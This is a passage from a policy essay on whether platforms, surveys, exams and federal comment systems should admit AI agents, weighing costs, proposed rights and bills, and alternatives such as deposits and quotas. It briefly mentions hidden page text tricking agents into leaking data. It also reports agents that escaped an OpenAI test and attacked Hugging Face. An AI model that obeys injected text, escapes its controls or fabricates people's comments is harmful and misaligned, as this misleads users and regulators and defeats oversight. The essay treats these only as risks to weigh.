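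The form stops favouring people over agents when an agent costs less than $1 per comment, the assumed value of three minutes of a person's time. If the form took ten minutes, the threshold would be $3.33. Failed attempts raise the cost per comment, but not necessarily above the threshold. If four attempts in five failed and every attempt cost 5 cents, each successful comment would cost 25 cents.

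A sender may keep going even above that threshold if the stakes are high enough. Someone who would gain only $5,000 from 20,000 comments will stop once they cost more than 25 cents each. But the rules before the South Coast board would have charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, according to Takemura. At $1 per comment, the same campaign would cost $20,000, which a manufacturer would have paid in fees on 400 heaters at the lowest rate. A company facing such fees could easily afford the campaign. A screen-only restriction is therefore unlikely to deter an industry, though it may deter a prankster or a spammer.

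Supporters of a genuine campaign give up the $20,000 worth of time, three minutes each, and some will give up on commenting instead, whereas the organiser of a fake campaign pays the $1,000 himself. An anonymous faker had no approved key to lose when GSA closed the API, so the closure did not affect him. A dishonest organisation with a key lost a convenience, but could replace it cheaply if its agents could pass the CAPTCHA.

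The premise holds up better for paid surveys, where good detection makes cheating unprofitable and a typing test barely inconveniences honest respondents.

### What closing an API gives up

When GSA closed the comment API, it also gave up the revocable keys, certifications and rate limits it had used to control organisations that filed in bulk. The API's documentation had required every submission to show that it came through the API, so the closure also removed a label that agencies could use to separate those comments from the rest.

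A platform with a working API can lose information by closing it, even if the number of messages falls. This matters less for surveys and coursework, which never had an API for submitting answers. For banks, offering an interface with limited tokens looks better than refusing access.

### What legitimate users lose

A survey researcher and her respondents lose little when she refuses agents. The person who wanted an agent to answer loses a dollar or so, and the researcher avoids an answer she can't use. Supervised exams impose a greater burden, which falls on students who can't easily travel. In both cases the channel would be of little use without the rule.

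It is harder to judge whether refusing access did more good than harm for public comments. Nobody has measured how many supporters of advocacy groups gave up on commenting after the API closed, or how many fake comments the closure prevented. GSA hasn't said that it prevented any. On the available evidence, the closure probably harmed legitimate users more than it protected the process.

When shopping and banking platforms refuse agents, developers may never build some agents that users would have wanted, a loss users don't see. *Delegation Rights* analyses this as a "hold-up" problem. After a developer spends money making its agent work well on a platform, the platform can block the agent or demand a share of the profits. A developer who expects this will invest less. If users could always bring any agent, the developer would invest more in what the agent can do but too little in safety,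 since the platform and other users would bear some of the harm.

In the model, user control is better when users and developers create most of the value, and platform control is better when the main concerns are identity, privacy or harm to others. A vacuum filter fits the first case, and a Slack archive full of colleagues' messages fits the second. But the simulations use illustrative numbers, so they don't show where a real shop or bank falls between those extremes.

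### The case for a right to use an agent

The researchers Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas argued in January 2026 that "users have the right to deploy AI agents" on services they can use themselves. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) lists their four conditions. The agent must work through the user's own browser and login, act only on the user's instructions, identify itself as an agent acting for a specific user, and collect no more data than the transaction needs.

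Fradkin and Imas point out that people are already allowed to hire a personal shopper or use a browser extension that finds coupons, PPC Land reports. If platforms can ban outside agents, users may be left with agents that the platform supplies, which they call "bowling-shoe agents" after the shoes a bowling alley supplies to its visitors. Such an agent may serve the platform's advertisers better than the customer. Fradkin and Imas accept that criminals can trick agents into entering payment details, but they want security standards instead of a ban, perhaps with platforms certifying particular agents.

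These conditions are stricter than they look. The proposed right wouldn't have covered Comet's agent, because Perplexity chose not to identify it to Amazon. But Perplexity would have had less reason to hide the agent if Amazon had been required to let it in.

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) objects to making anti-hacking law depend on where an agent runs, since developers are moving agents to their own servers. He wants courts to presume that a developer shares the user's permission to access a platform while its agent is doing the user's task. The developer would lose that protection if it used the user's login for its own purposes, such as gathering data for another project. His argument concerns only anti-hacking law, so a platform could still suspend the user's account or block the agent.

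Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. They also say that agents should identify themselves and platforms should disclose what they block. Any restriction should respond to a concrete risk, be the mildest one that works, and do more good than harm. They accept server load, fraud and other people's privacy as legitimate reasons, and would let a support group for humans exclude agents. They reject protecting a platform's competitive position as a reason, and doubt that protecting its advertising revenue is enough, because people may already use ad blockers.

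An obvious objection to letting a customer's agent use her account is that many services forbid her to share it with a friend. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for his own account, whereas software would never have become a customer. This is a good answer for a newspaper subscription, but it leaves out the agent's developer, which may charge its users a subscription fee for reading the newspaper to them.

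Boulos has also defended access as a matter of liberty. He argues that private companies now set many of the rules people live under, using algorithms to decide what people see and how much they pay, and that a loyal agent would give people some power to push back. He adds that laws against discrimination don't help because platforms refuse everyone's agents alike. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns that agents run by the dominant companies would deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave their platforms. It calls for public access to capable models, common technical standards and rules against shutting out competitors.

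EFF focuses more on automated reading of public pages than on automated use of accounts. Journalists use automated tools to investigate discrimination, and the Internet Archive uses them to preserve websites. EFF fears that if bots have to prove their identity, sites will turn away competitors, dissidents and anyone who can't pay for a licence. It concedes that AI bots can slow small sites or knock them offline. Its argument is strong for letting software read a public price list, but it doesn't establish that software should be able to answer a survey or open a bank account.

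Disabled users have one of the best cases for using an agent. A blind person may already use a screen reader, which reads a page aloud, and Pattison and colleagues note that the law has long protected such tools. An agent can also find the right box on a badly designed form and fill it in. It would be difficult to exempt disabled people from a ban on agents, because the site would have to ask visitors about their disabilities or trust anyone who claimed one. Admitting all agents that stay within a small limit would help disabled users without asking them about their disabilities.

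Small organisations have a similar problem because they have less money and fewer staff. A large company can negotiate a licence or write its own software, but the archivists and start-ups that EFF mentions may be able to do neither. *Fighting bots is fighting humans* argues that login walls and CAPTCHAs make the web worse for everybody, and suggests treating an agent that fetches a page for its user much like a browser.

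The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, would turn part of this case into law. According to Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, it would cover platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. These platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms through a separate interface, and agents would have to put their users' interests first. Warner's office, in *AI AGENT Act* (2026), presents the bill as a way for start-ups to compete with the biggest technology companies. The bill wouldn't force a survey panel the size of Prolific, which has 200,000 participants, to accept agents.

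### How platforms and sceptics reply

Rinehart objects that a right to use agents would make the government override private contracts, and that companies would have to rebuild their systems before anyone had settled the standards. He also doubts the comparison with personal shoppers. A human shopper is slow, while a user can run many copies of an agent at once, and a travel agent owes duties to the customer that software doesn't yet owe. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may produce 20 times as much traffic as a person. That figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, a platform has good reason to limit or charge for requests, though that alone doesn't justify refusing an agent that stays within the limit.

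Platforms also say that they own their servers and shouldn't have to help competitors. US competition law mostly doesn't require them to, which is why supporters of access want new legislation. Ownership should count for more when people have alternatives, such as a customer who can buy a filter from another shop. Someone who wants to comment on a federal rule can only file with the federal government.

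The security objection is more serious. Hidden text on a web page can trick an agent into disclosing private information or buying the wrong thing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Warner's bill doesn't settle who pays when an approved agent exceeds its instructions, and that compulsory access might give attackers more ways in. Days before Warner introduced the bill, the AI platform Hugging Face reported an attack by agents that turned out to have escaped from an OpenAI test. Those agents weren't acting for customers, so the attack is weak evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave. But it is a reason to let platforms cut off a dangerous agent quickly, which the bill would allow. The bill also requires records of what an agent did and why, which Goodman doubts are technically possible yet.

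Supporters of access have the better case where a service needs only the user's permission. Their argument fails for exams and surveys, where the user is entitled only to give her own answers. A student may not send a friend to sit her exam, and she may not send an agent for the same reason. Public comments to a government agency fall in between. An AI agent can type a woman's comment without changing what the government learns, but if it invents her experience of a clinic, it gives the government false evidence.

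### Alternatives to refusal

An agency can make fake volume less useful by weighing what comments say instead of counting them, though this doesn't help a poll, which has to count responses. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, recommended tools for grouping identical comments. Randolph May, a senior fellow of the Conference, warned in a separate statement against treating the process as a plebiscite. The EPA posts one sample of a mass mailing with the total number of copies, which reduces the reward for sending 20,000 of them. But AI can word each copy differently, and somebody still has to read them. Agencies are trying AI for that too. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds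 New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, though former officials warn that courts could overturn the resulting rules.

Fees would make mass faking expensive again. A charge of $1 per comment would raise the faker's bill from $1,000 to $21,000, but a citizen shouldn't have to pay to tell her government that a rule will hurt her. A refundable deposit is fairer. If an agency took $5 per comment, checked one comment in ten and kept the deposit on any fake it found, the faker would expect to lose 50 cents per comment, or $10,000 in all, and would need $100,000 up front. An honest commenter would get her money back, though she would need a bank card and $5 to spare. Deposits suit restaurant reservations and requests for roofers' quotes better than public comments.

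Quotas make people choose where to send their messages. Freelancer.com gives free members six bids a month, and sells 50 for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95. With six bids, a worker has a reason to pick jobs that suit her, so the employer can learn something from her bid even if AI wrote the letter. Selling larger quotas weakens this incentive, because at about 9 cents a bid she can afford to be less choosy. A quota also fails if one person can open fifty accounts, which a personhood credential would help prevent.

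Agents can also be given a separate, labelled channel. ACUS recommended that agencies flag computer-generated comments or store them separately, and that they let an organiser submit one comment with many signatures. The comment API could have served as a separate channel for organisations. Shops can do something similar. According to Rinehart, Shopify requires a human review step for agents that buy on a customer's behalf, which is much milder than eBay's ban. *Delegation Rights* proposes giving certified agents protected access and letting platforms refuse the rest. Honest senders will use a labelled channel only if it offers them a benefit, such as fewer CAPTCHAs, and if readers don't ignore everything that arrives through it. The channel won't identify agents that use the ordinary form.

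Finally, an agency can ask a sample of the people named on messages whether they sent them. This can expose a fake campaign quickly. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails about a gas pipeline and learned that the people named hadn't sent them, Takemura reports. Estimating the share of fake messages takes far more replies. At the South Coast air district, three of the five people who answered knew nothing of their letters. Even if those five had been a random sample, the true share of such letters could have been from about 15% to 95%. With 200 replies, the district could have estimated it to within about seven percentage points, but at the same response rate it would have had to contact nearly 7,000 people.

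An agency could get more replies by telling commenters in advance that it might contact them, and by contacting them soon after a comment arrives. It shouldn't rely only on the email address supplied with the comment, because someone who fakes a comment can supply their own address. A letter to the address on the electoral roll would be harder to intercept and would cost the agency only postage for each name in the sample.
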